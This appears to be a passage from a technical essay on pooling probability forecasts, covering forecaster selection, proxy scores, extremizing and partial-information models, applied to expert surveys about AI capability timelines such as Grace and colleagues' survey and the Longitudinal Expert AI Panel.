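Their 14 datasets each had 50 to 122 questions and 20 to 3,086 people. Four came from the Good Judgment Project and three from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. In the other seven, from researchers at MIT, participants received all the questions at once. The table gives average Brier scores, halved to match the 0-to-1 scale. Its last column shows the range across the five ways of choosing people.

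| Source | Plain mean of everyone | Average log odds, doubled | Plain mean of chosen forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project (4 datasets) | 0.081 | 0.041 | 0.041–0.044 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition (3) | 0.090 | 0.072 | 0.079–0.088 |
| MIT (7) | 0.205 | 0.263 | 0.160–0.172 |
| All 14 | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.111–0.115 |

Choosing forecasters cut the overall score by 21% to 24% compared with the plain mean, and the score used to choose them made little difference. But on the Good Judgment Project data, doubling the average log odds gave the same improvement without judging any forecasters, although doing both lowered the score further, to about 0.034. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, doubling alone did better than choosing forecasters. The strongest case for choosing comes from the MIT data, where doubling made the score worse, but most of the gain from choosing there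 came from two of the seven datasets.

Wang and colleagues excluded everyone with fewer than 15 forecasts, so their results don't cover very short records. They attribute the small gains in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to its having fewer answers per person, an average of between 28 and 37. That can't be the whole explanation, because one of the competition's datasets averaged 37 answers per person and showed no gain, while a Good Judgment Project dataset with 40 showed a large one. The Good Judgment Project dataset also had five times as many forecasts per question, which gave a better reference for judging each person.

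There is no evidence that any of these scores would help a panel whose members answer five questions each. The scores that compare pairs of people are especially unsuitable because they need questions that both people answered. Pairs of members on ForecastBench's public panel had only two such questions on average.

### Individuals as accurate as a crowd

Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023), in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, ran an experiment in which everyone forecast the same events at the same times. Unlike in a forecasting tournament, nobody could appear more skilled by choosing easy questions or answering late. An earlier presentation of the study, *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (2021), reports that the main analysis covered 175 online workers who completed five rounds of forecasts, three weeks apart, on 11 events in US politics, the economy and the COVID-19 pandemic.

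The researchers used a variant called the expected Brier score. It averages the Brier scores that a person would get under each possible outcome, weighted by the probability that the crowd gives to that outcome. For a yes-or-no question, this equals

(p − c)² + c(1 − c)

which is the proxy score plus an amount that doesn't depend on the person's forecast.

People's average expected scores had a correlation of 0.66 with their actual Brier scores. The researchers then split the 11 events into groups of five and six in all 462 possible ways. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that expected scores on one group had an average correlation of 0.43 with actual scores on the other. With only five or six questions, expected scores predicted accuracy on the remaining questions almost as well as actual scores did.

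In each round, the researchers also ranked people by their expected scores so far and tracked the leaders' next forecasts. The single top scorer was about as accurate as the average of a much larger random group, but this could have been luck because the same person ranked first every time. People picked at random from the top 50 also did better than people picked at random from the whole panel, mainly because they made fewer large errors.

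Larger groups of top scorers were no better than large random groups. Averaging already cancels most large errors, so the method matched a crowd's accuracy with fewer people but didn't improve on it. An organiser with three forecasts per question therefore has more to gain from the method than one with a hundred. The gain would probably be smaller in a panel of vetted specialists, who should make fewer careless errors than online workers.

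### The expert who is right alone

All these methods fail when a crowd shares an error and one expert avoids it. Suppose four experts give every AI milestone in a long series a probability of 0.2, a fifth gives every one 0.8, and 80% of the milestones are reached. The fifth expert's average Brier score is 0.16 and the others' is 0.52.

Her proxy score is (0.8 − 0.2)², or 0.36. For each of the others, the mean of the remaining four forecasts is 0.35, so the proxy score is 0.0225. If weights are inversely proportional to these scores, the best forecaster gets 1.5% of the total weight. The pooled forecast is then 0.21, with an average Brier score of 0.51. Equal weights would give a pooled forecast of 0.32 and an average Brier score of 0.39.

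More questions would only make the organiser more confident in the wrong weights. Surrogate scores can't fix this here. For each expert, the mean of the others' forecasts is the same on every milestone, so the stand-in is just as likely to be 1 whether or not a milestone is reached. Its two error rates then add up to 1, and the formula would divide by zero. This is a concern for AI forecasts because experts may have underestimated progress together, as a later section discusses.

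The defence is that accurate people usually agree with each other because they are all close to the truth, whereas careless people err in different directions. Atanasov and Himmelstein tested this on 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters. Proxy scores from half of a person's questions had a correlation of 0.60 with accuracy on the other half, compared with 0.74 for past accuracy and 0.27 for intelligence tests. Proxy scores were the best predictor among the measures they compared that need no outcomes.

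Even a crude measure of similarity between forecasters tracks accuracy well. It turns every forecast into a yes or a no and counts how often a person agrees with each of the others. Atanasov and Himmelstein list four tests in which the measure's rank correlation with accuracy on the same questions was between 0.56 and 0.84.

But the majority was right on 86% to 96% of questions in the seven tournament datasets that Wang and colleagues used. In four of the MIT datasets it was right less than 70% of the time, and the advantage of choosing people by agreement largely disappeared. The chosen people's pooled forecasts had average Brier scores between 0.216 and 0.240, against 0.231 for the plain mean. In one of the four datasets, all five ways of choosing people made the pool worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

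Nobody can yet check how often a crowd is right about the 2040s. An organiser can compute proxy scores on short-term questions and see whether they predict accuracy there, but even if they do, the crowd could still share an error about the longer term. It seems reasonable to use the scores to give less weight to people who stray from the crowd in all directions. Someone who consistently strays in one direction may know something the others don't, so the organiser should ask for her reasons before reducing her weight.

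Researchers at MIT devised the "surprisingly popular" method, which asks people for their own answer and for their prediction of what others will say, then picks the answer that proves more popular than people predicted. The idea is that informed people know their view is unusual, while the rest expect everyone to agree with them. Wang and colleagues tested a version for probabilities, which doubles the mean forecast and subtracts the mean prediction of other people's forecasts. On the MIT datasets it scored 0.211, slightly worse than the plain mean.

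Proxy scores also create a bad incentive if the organiser announces them. Omar believes the event has a 0.9 chance, but if he expects the others to average 0.39, he gets his best proxy score by reporting 0.39. A whole panel could even agree to report 0.5 for every question and receive perfect scores.

### Forecasting the panel's later verdict

Some organisers make this incentive explicit by asking people to predict what others will conclude, which gives the organisers something to score when the event itself is too vague or distant. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI specialists. In one question, it described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would, at that time, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality.

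The average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute's report first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, and the institute corrected the report to describe the figure as an expected share of panelists.

Suppose Rosa thinks that rapid progress has a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 95% of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose the rapid scenario anyway. The share she expects is

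0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 15% = 23%

Sven thinks that rapid progress has a 40% chance, but he expects the panel to be reluctant to call it rapid. He predicts a share of 50% if it happens and 5% if it doesn't:

0.40 × 50% + 0.60 × 5% = 23%

Rosa and Sven give the same answer, although he thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as she does. An expert's predicted share is certain to match her probability only if she expects the panel to be unanimous and right whether or not rapid progress happens.

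The best answer also depends on the scoring. The panel used squared error, so Rosa's best answer was the expected share, 23%. If the panel had used the absolute gap, her best answer would have been 15%, the share she is 90% sure of seeing.

We can't tell from the correction what the respondents meant. The question came with more than three pages of scenario descriptions, and at least one respondent, a superforecaster, said he had misread it. The published average probably mixes predicted shares with probabilities of rapid progress, in unknown proportions.

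The institute chose this design partly because anyone can count the panel's votes, while people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. It also argued that the question separates a stubborn expert's own view from what she expects her colleagues to say. As for the mistake, the institute argued that it had little effect on the report's main findings, which rested on several kinds of evidence.

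Asking two questions would avoid the confusion. The organiser can ask for each expert's own probability of rapid progress and use that in the pool, then ask what share of the panel will choose that scenario and score the answer in 2030. If experts also say what share they expect with and without rapid progress, she can check whether their answers are consistent. Rosa's 95% and 15%, together with her overall answer of 23%, imply that her probability of rapid progress is (23 − 15)/(95 − 15), or 10%.

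## Extremizing the pooled probability

Before using a crowd's mean forecast as a stand-in for the outcome, Witkowski and colleagues moved it outward, from 0.6 to 0.69. This is extremizing. In its simplest version, the organiser multiplies the pooled log odds by a factor d:

extremized log odds = d × pooled log odds

A factor above 1 moves the pooled probability away from one half, and a factor below 1 moves it closer. A factor of 2 moves 0.6 to 0.69.

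Suppose three experts all say 0.7. Their pooled log odds are 0.85, and extremizing by a factor of 1.5 raises this to 1.27, a probability of 0.78. If each expert started from a base rate of one half and has evidence that is independent of the others' given the outcome, Bayes' rule multiplies their individual odds of 7 to 3. The combined odds are then 12.7 to 1, a probability of 0.93, which is the same as extremizing by a factor of 3, the number of experts. If all three had read the same report and nothing else, the pooled probability should still be 0.7.

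Extremizing is risky when the organiser doesn't know which of these situations she is in. Moving a forecast from 0.70 to 0.78 improves its expected Brier score only if the event's true probability is above 0.74, the midpoint.

### Why pools are too cautious

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives two explanations for why pooled forecasts are too cautious. One is that the probability scale is compressed at its ends, so random errors tend to pull the mean toward one half. Suppose the evidence supports 0.9, and three experts judge it with errors of −1.5, 0 and +1.5 in log odds. They report 0.67, 0.90 and 0.98. The errors cancel in log odds, but the mean forecast is only 0.85 because there is much less room above 0.9 than below it. The median and the odds-based pool are both 0.90, so neither needs correcting.

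The other explanation is that each expert has only part of the evidence. An expert who knows she is missing information should stay closer to the base rate than she would if she knew everything her colleagues know. Each forecast can be sensible, but when the experts know different things, the mean, the median and the odds-based pool are all too cautious given what the group knows between them.

Baron and colleagues point out that the median can help separate the two effects. If past medians were about right but past means were too close to one half, the cause was random error. If the medians were also too close to one half, the experts probably had separate evidence.

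*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) shows that a weighted average of differing forecasts is never the best pool, even if the forecasts contain no noise and each forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events she gives 70% happen 70% of the time. How far an organiser should move the average depends on what the experts know in common, so it can't be determined from this result alone.

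### How much the evidence overlaps

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates the problem with a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. If a coin drawn at random lands heads, the probability that it is the two-headed coin is 2/3. If two forecasters both say 2/3 after watching the same flip, the pooled probability should be 2/3. If they watched different flips of the same coin, it has landed heads twice and the pooled probability should be 4/5. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the forecasts can be right in both.

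Their partial information framework treats disagreement as a result of experts using different parts of the available evidence. In the simplest model, many small pieces of evidence count for or against an event, and the event happens if their total is positive. Each of n experts sees a share δ of the evidence, and any two experts have a share λ of their evidence in common. The best pool averages the forecasts on the probit scale (the bell-curve scale used in the item response models) and multiplies the average by

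γ × √(1 − δ) / √(1 − γδ), where γ = n / (1 + (n − 1)λ)

The next table applies this to three experts who each say 0.7 and have seen a fifth of the evidence.

| Evidence any two experts share | Multiplier | Pool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 0.99 |
| 25% | 2.3 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 0.73 |
| All | 1.0 | 0.70 |

The pooled probability in the first row is even higher than the 0.93 from Bayes' rule because "separate evidence" has a different meaning in this model. A fixed total of evidence decides the outcome, and each of the three experts has seen a different part of it, for a combined 60%.

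Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar tested the model on forecasts by 44 superforecasters for 123 events, made in the first three days after each question opened. They estimated the two shares separately for each question, using only the forecasts. They treated forecasts far from one half as a sign of well-informed experts and similar forecasts as a sign of overlapping evidence. The model's pool averaged a Brier score of 0.123, against 0.128 for the odds-based pool and 0.132 for the mean. The improvement is modest, but the method needed no outcomes. It did need many forecasts per question, and every question in this test had at least 17.

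In this model, greater expertise can either raise or lower the multiplier. Experts who know more justify a larger multiplier if their knowledge differs, but experts who know nearly everything relevant must know much the same things, which justifies a smaller one. Satopää and colleagues report that the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needs little or no extremizing, which they attribute to the members being well informed and working together. They also found that forecasts from groups who rated their own expertise more highly needed less extremizing.

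### Pushing in the wrong direction

All the examples so far have had a base rate of one half. Suppose instead that an event happens 10% of the time, and three experts with independent evidence each say 0.3. Multiplying the log odds by 1.5 lowers the pooled probability from 0.3 to 0.22. But each expert has found evidence that the event is more likely than usual, which raises its odds from 1:9 to 3:7, a factor of 3.86. By Bayes' rule, three independent pieces of evidence of that strength raise the odds by a factor of 57, to about 6.4:1, or a probability of 0.86.

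The remedy is to measure the push from the base rate. If b is the base rate in log odds, then

extremized log odds = b + d × (pooled log odds − b)

In this example, a factor of 3 gives 0.86, matching Bayes' rule, and a cautious factor of 1.5 gives 0.46. Setting b to zero gives the simpler formula.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, define extremizing as moving a forecast away from the base rate. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, they consider a 40% forecast of rain more extreme than a 30% forecast, although 40% is closer to one half. They explain that an average of expert forecasts usually needs extremizing because each forecast already includes the base rate, so the average gives the base rate too much weight relative to the experts' combined evidence.

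When experts share evidence, the mean of their forecasts may need to be made less extreme instead of more. In one of their examples, retold here with loans, two experts forecast whether the next borrower will default. Before seeing any data, both regard every default rate as equally likely. Each looks at two past borrowers. The first expert sees two defaults and gives a probability of 0.75, while the second sees one and gives 0.50. The mean of their forecasts is 0.625.

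If the two experts looked at four different borrowers, they saw three defaults, and the right forecast is 4/6, or 0.67. If one borrower was in both samples, that borrower must have defaulted, because everyone the first expert looked at did. The experts then saw only two defaults among three borrowers, and the right forecast is 3/5, or 0.60. The mean is too high here because it counts the shared default twice. Correcting it means moving the pooled forecast toward the base rate, which is called anti-extremizing.

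The published version of this work, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, reports that the method made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the dataset. This happened much more often when the base rate lay between the forecasts, as it would if one expert said 5% and another 30% for rain in Phoenix. An organiser can check whether the base rate lies between the forecasts without any outcomes. The 18% to 73% range may not apply to human experts. In the 2017 version's two tests, on loan defaults and defective used cars, the forecasts came from three machine learning models trained on the same data, so their evidence overlapped heavily.

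The base rate is often uncertain too, and the result depends on it. With three forecasts of 0.3 and a factor of 1.5, a base rate of 0.1 gives a pool of 0.46, a base rate of 0.2 gives 0.36, and a base rate of 0.3 leaves the pool at 0.3. Many questions have no obvious historical frequency to use. A reader of a post by Jaime Sevilla, discussed below, suggested using the forecast from an earlier round of the same question, or the forecast of a well-calibrated group without specialist knowledge. Both ideas make sense because the best reference point is the probability justified by what the experts all knew before adding their own evidence. If every expert has read the same survey and it alone justifies 0.3, the organiser should extremize away from 0.3, whatever the historical frequency was.

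### Factors fitted to past outcomes

An organiser who knows enough outcomes can use them to estimate the factor. Satopää and colleagues did this with their simple logit model, using forecasts from more than 1,300 experts on geopolitical questions. *Aggregating forecasts* reports that they estimated the factor with the best Brier score to be between 1.16 and 3.92. It also reports that the forecasts didn't follow the distribution the model assumes, but that the model's pooled forecasts still beat the mean and the median.

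If three experts each give a probability of 0.7, extremizing with a factor of 1.16 gives a pooled probability of 0.73, while a factor of 3.92 gives 0.97. If the event doesn't happen, the second forecast has a Brier score of 0.93, compared with 0.49 without extremizing.

A factor that works for geopolitical questions may also fail on others. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues described earlier, doubling the log odds helped on the Good Judgment Project's questions, where the majority was usually right, but hurt on the MIT questions, where the majority was often wrong. Moving the pooled probability away from one half improves the forecast only when it is already on the correct side, so a factor fitted to easy questions will be too large for hard ones.

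The reference point can be estimated from outcomes as well. Powell, Satopää and colleagues, in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, write extremizing as a straight line, which lets an analyst fit an intercept and a slope by regression. On the log odds scale, the line is

extremized log odds = a + d × pooled log odds

and the implied base rate, in log odds, is a/(1 − d). With a slope of 1.5, an intercept of 1.1 corresponds to a base rate of 10%. Leaving out the intercept fixes the reference point at one half.

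Powell and colleagues' own method adds a third term, based on how lopsided the forecasts are. A long tail on one side suggests that a minority disagrees, and the method uses past outcomes to determine whether to move the pool toward such minorities or away from them. This might help when only one expert is right, but three forecasts are too few to reveal a tail. Powell and colleagues also apply their line to the log odds of the mean forecast instead of the mean of the log odds, so that one forecast of 0 can't force the pool to 0.

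### A factor for each number of experts

In a sparse table, one question may have three forecasts and another thirty. A single factor can't suit both, because a larger group usually has more separate evidence to combine. The table below gives γ from the partial information model for different group sizes. γ is close to the full multiplier when the experts' combined evidence still leaves the outcome very uncertain. The last column gives a factor that the organiser can use without knowing the overlap.

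| Experts | 20% overlap | 50% overlap | 80% overlap | Neyman and Roughgarden's factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.11 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 2.14 | 1.50 | 1.15 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 1.19 | 1.53 |
| 50 | 4.63 | 1.96 | 1.24 | 1.71 |

If experts share most of their evidence, group size has little effect on the right extremizing factor. With 20% overlap, however, a factor that works for 50 forecasts is more than twice as large as it should be for three. A factor borrowed from the Good Judgment Project, where hundreds of people answered each question, can therefore be too large for a small group.

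Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, looked for the extremizing factor with the best worst-case guarantee when the organiser knows the base rate but not how the experts' evidence is related. They scored a pool by the share of the possible improvement it achieves, with 0% for forecasting the base rate and 100% for a forecaster who had seen all the experts' evidence.

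Without some restriction, no pool can guarantee any improvement. Suppose two experts each see a separate coin flip, and the event happens if the flips differ. Each has to say 0.5, although together they know the answer. Neyman and Roughgarden exclude such cases by assuming, roughly, that each additional expert's evidence adds less than it would have added to a smaller group. Their factor for n experts is then

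d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) / (n² − n − 1)

The extremizing factor rises with the number of experts but never exceeds √3, or about 1.73. With five experts, the mean is guaranteed to achieve 34% of the possible improvement, and extremizing it by a factor of 1.53 raises the guarantee to 41%.

The guarantee is low because the same factor has to work in very different situations. The right factor is 1 if all n experts have the same evidence, but n if the quantity they are forecasting is the sum of n independent numbers and each expert has seen a different one. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that no fixed factor can guarantee more than 4n/(n + 1)² of the possible improvement in both situations. The limit is 56% for five experts and 8% for 50. An organiser has much more to gain from finding out which situation she is in than from fine-tuning the factor.

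### The test on Metaculus

Neyman and Roughgarden derived their factor for extremizing the plain average of estimates of quantities such as economic growth. Sevilla (2021) applied it to log odds in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* and tested it on 899 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. All the pools in this table give more weight to recent forecasts.

| Pool | Brier score |
|---|---|
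| Mean | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.121 |
| Odds-based pool | 0.116 |
| Odds-based pool, Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, pushed from 50% | 0.111 |
| Odds-based pool, factor of 1.55 chosen in hindsight | 0.111 |
| Odds-based pool, Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, pushed from 36% | 0.106 |

The theoretical factor was fixed in advance, so it is encouraging that it did as well as a factor fitted to the same questions. Pushing the pooled probability away from 36% instead of 50% improved the score by the same amount again, but 36% was the share of these questions that resolved yes, which nobody could have known beforehand. Sevilla recommended that version more hesitantly, for platforms where the share stays fairly constant.

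In this test, giving recent forecasts more weight helped more than extremizing. The odds-based pool scored 0.130 without either adjustment. Recency weighting improved the score by 0.014, and extremizing improved it by only another 0.005. Sevilla also reported Neyman's own view that an organiser should ultimately choose the extremizing factor from data.

### Specialists who read the same papers

Forecasts pooled from a panel of specialists probably need less extremizing than those from an open crowd of the same size. Three machine learning researchers who answer a question about a benchmark are likely to have read the same papers and talked to the same people. If they share 80% of their evidence, three forecasts of 0.7 justify a pooled probability of 0.73, as shown in the earlier table. A researcher, an economist and a chip engineer might share only 25%, in which case the same three forecasts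 would justify 0.89. A larger factor may therefore be appropriate for questions that attract people from several fields, even within one panel.

The overlap percentages in these examples are guesses, and a sparse table provides little data for better estimates. *Partial Information Framework* measures the overlap between two forecasters by how closely their forecasts move together across questions, which requires far more shared questions than most pairs of experts have. Asking each expert for her main sources would give a cruder but probably more useful measure.

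Extremizing also magnifies any bias from missing answers. In the earlier example where the mean was 65% instead of 50%, extremizing by a factor of 1.5 moves it to 72%, so the error grows from 15 points to 22. The organiser should correct for missing answers first, and if she can't, she has a good reason not to extremize.

Like odds-based pooling, extremizing can produce probabilities that don't add up across related questions. If exactly one of three outcomes must happen and the pooled probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, extremizing by a factor of 1.5 turns them into 0.65, 0.22 and 0.04, which sum to 0.90. The organiser then has to rescale them or adjust all three together.

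### One-off questions

An organiser without past outcomes can still learn something from the forecasts on the question itself. In *Regularized Aggregation of One-Off Probability Predictions*, Satopää assumes that forecasters may disagree because they have different evidence or because their judgments are noisy. Different evidence can explain only a limited amount of disagreement among well-calibrated forecasters, so his method attributes the rest to noise and combines the forecasts accordingly. The user doesn't have to choose any settings. The method beat simple averaging on forecasts from a four-year tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community.

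Very close agreement is also a reason to be cautious about extremizing. In a comment on Sevilla's post, a researcher who helped derive the worst-case factor suspected that a pool should move less when the experts' forecasts are close together, since they probably know the same things. A fixed factor ignores the spread, so it moves three forecasts of 0.7 exactly as far as three widely spread forecasts that average 0.7 in log odds. With only three forecasts, though, the spread depends heavily on luck, so an organiser can't infer much from it.

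### Pooling without a known base rate

Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, study how well an organiser can pool two experts' forecasts without knowing the base rate or the experts' evidence. They assume that the experts' evidence is independent once the underlying situation is fixed. That situation, such as the state of the atmosphere, determines the probability of the event but not necessarily whether it happens. They recommend multiplying each expert's log odds by 0.585 and adding the results, which is equivalent to averaging the log odds and multiplying by 1.17.

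They measure a pool by its expected squared distance from the forecast of someone who knows everything about the setup. In the worst case, this distance is 0.0255 for their rule and 0.0625 for the plain mean. They also prove that no rule can guarantee a distance below 0.0234, so theirs is close to the best possible.

One of their examples shows why the recommended factor is so small. Suppose the base rate is 0.8 and two experts each say 8/9, or odds of 8 to 1. Adding their log odds, which is the same as multiplying the average by a factor of 2, gives odds of 64 to 1 and a probability of 0.985. But the base rate's odds of 4 to 1 are part of both forecasts and should count only once, so the right odds are 16 to 1, a probability of 0.941. The recommended rule gives 0.92, slightly too cautious. If the base rate had been one half, 0.985 would have been correct, and an organiser who sees only the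 two forecasts can't tell these cases apart.

A rule with a good worst-case guarantee can still push the forecast in the wrong direction. If two independent experts say 0.3 and the base rate is 0.1, Bayes' rule gives 0.62, but the recommended rule gives 0.27. The guarantee also depends on independence. Chen and colleagues show that if the experts' evidence can be related in any way, no rule has a better worst case than ignoring both experts and always forecasting one half.

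*Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) considers the opposite case, in which the organiser knows how often each situation occurs and what each expert says in it. In one example, three situations are equally common. The first expert says 0.3 in situations A and B and 0.7 in C. The second says 0.1 in A and 0.6 in B and C. If both are well calibrated, the probability in A must be 0.1. The first expert's 0.3 is the average of the probabilities in A and B, so the probability in B must be 0.5. When the experts say 0.3 and 0.6, the situation is B and the correct pooled probability is 0.5, compared with a mean of 0.45. The organiser needs no extremizing factor, but must know far more about what each expert says in each situation than a handful of answers can show.

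## Forecasts of AI capability

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The survey covered 39 tasks for AI, such as folding laundry or building a payment website from scratch, but each person answered questions about only four, chosen at random. This deliberately left about 90% of the person-by-task table empty, yet each task still received around 250 estimates. Many of the forecasts are now out of date, but the design remains a good example of how to collect forecasts on many questions without tiring respondents.

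### From three points to one curve

For each task, a researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2038 and 90% by 2063. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs. This turns them into a smooth curve that rises from 0 toward 1 as the years pass. The pool is the average height of the curves in each year:

pooled probability by year t = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

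Fᵢ(t) is the probability, on person i's curve, that the task will be feasible by year t. The average curve is the plain mean from the start of the report, calculated separately for each year. The headline date for a task is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%.

A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three of a person's points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that some curves fit badly. One researcher had given a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Still, the pooled forecast hardly changed when Adamczewski switched to curves that match every point exactly.

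The choice between mean and median matters much more. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and separately when they could do every occupation. The next table shows Adamczewski's calculations of the year by which each pool reaches a given probability.

| Question and pool | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
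| All occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Grace and colleagues put the middle date for occupations at 2116.) The median gives a narrower forecast than the mean, with less probability on the very near or very distant future. The two differ because the answers are lopsided. When people were asked for the chance that all occupations would be automatable within 20 years, most gave a probability near zero and a minority gave high ones, so the mean was 12% and the median was 2%.

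Adamczewski used the median in his summary but had very low confidence that it was an improvement. He couldn't use the odds-based pool because in nearly every year some of the fitted curves were too close to 0 or 1. The plain mean resembled an odds-based pool that keeps every forecast between about 10% and about 90%. Those limits are severe for a survey that asked people for their 10% and 90% dates.

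### Questions that change the answer

Half of the researchers received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, while the other half received fixed years and supplied the probabilities. For the question about all tasks, the first group's pooled forecast reached 50% after 17 years and the second group's after 34.

The raw answers show the same conflict. Researchers asked how many years it would take for the chance to reach 50% gave a median answer of 20 years. Among those asked for the chance within a given number of years, the median was 30% at 20 years and did not reach 50% until 40 years.

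The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still, at almost 70 years. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be close to doing every occupation. Grace and colleagues couldn't explain the gap, but they point out two differences between the questions. People answered the occupation question after several others about particular jobs, including one about which job would be among the last to be automated, and they were told to assume no major disruption to science only in the task question.

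More respondents wouldn't help with any of this. If individual probabilities have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the mean of 250 answers has a standard error of about 2 points. The effect of wording is many times larger, and nobody knows which wording gives the more accurate forecast. Grace and colleagues gave the two formats equal weight, which is reasonable but has no deeper justification.

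### What the lottery bought

Tasks were assigned at random, so the answers missing from the table are missing completely at random among the people who took part. Participants who thought AI would never manage a task couldn't avoid being asked about it. Question formats were also assigned at random, so the difference between 17 and 34 years is due to the format rather than to which people preferred it.

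Four tasks per researcher are also enough to connect the researchers through shared tasks. About 64% of pairs of researchers had no task in common, but around 20 people answered any given pair of tasks, so there are many indirect links between researchers.

The lottery could not correct for bias from people who never opened the survey. Grace and colleagues reached 18,459 working email addresses and heard back from 15%. By the earlier formula for bounds, a pooled probability of 50% among those who answered is compatible with anything from 7.5% to 92.5% among everyone invited. Those bounds are far too pessimistic in practice. The organisers kept the invitations vague about the subject so that they wouldn't hear only from people with strong views about AI's future, and they offered $50 after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate. They also looked for signs of response bias and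 found none large enough to change the results much. Most of the protection against bias here comes from those precautions, and people give the lottery too much credit for it.

### A panel that answers every month

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, took the opposite approach to recruitment, choosing 339 people whom policymakers would likely consult: highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison. The panel began in June 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year project.

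This group is hand-picked, so its median represents prominent experts as the institute defines them, not AI researchers in general. But the same people answer repeatedly and put effort into their answers. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 of the 339 experts answered in August and September 2025, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts' response rate was about 82%, compared with 15% for Grace and colleagues' survey.

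With such a high response rate, the missing answers could not have moved the median far. One question in that wave asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems named in 2000, of which mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert gave 60%, a quarter gave less than 30%, and another quarter gave more than 81%. If all 62 absent experts had given very high probabilities, the median of the full panel would have been at the 61st percentile of the answers received, or roughly 70%. If they had all given very low ones, it would have been at the 39th percentile, or roughly 47%. The median is therefore usable even in the worst case, whatever the reason for the absences.

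The panel usually pools forecasts by taking the median of the experts' own median forecasts. It uses the mean when people divide 100% among several scenarios, as in the question about the panel's later verdict, because the medians don't always add up to 100%. For example, if three experts divide their forecasts among three scenarios as 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/10/60, the median for each scenario is 30% and the total is 90%.

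### Uncertainty within experts and disagreement between them

For quantities such as benchmark scores, panelists give a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. Murphy and colleagues turn these into a distribution for each expert and average the distributions. The spread of the result has two sources, and a standard identity separates them:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

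The first term measures the experts' own uncertainty, and the second measures their disagreement. Suppose one expert expects a score of 60 and another expects 80, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The first term is 10², or 100. The two means are each 10 points from their average of 70, so the second term is also 100. The total variance is 200, which gives the pooled distribution a standard deviation of about 14 points.

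The real panel is close to this example. Across all the questions that allowed experts to express uncertainty, 49% of the variance came from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. A single expert's forecast, even if it fully reports that expert's uncertainty, therefore captures only about half of the panel's total variance.

Whether the pooled distribution is too wide depends on why the experts disagree. If the two experts in the example differ only through slips of judgment, averaging should cancel much of the disagreement, and a spread closer to 10 points would be right. If one thinks a recent trend will continue and the other thinks it will stop, the full 14 points are needed, because one of them is probably wrong in a way that averaging can't fix. The division alone doesn't distinguish these cases. It also measures everything from the panel's own average,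 so it doesn't show how far that average is from the truth.

### The newer waves

The panel has since covered other subjects. The fourth wave was about how AI would affect AI research, and is described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The tenth was about AI's possible benefits, and is described in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

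The eighth wave returned to capability, using the evaluation group METR's time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the year by which each group gave an even chance that a model would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037.

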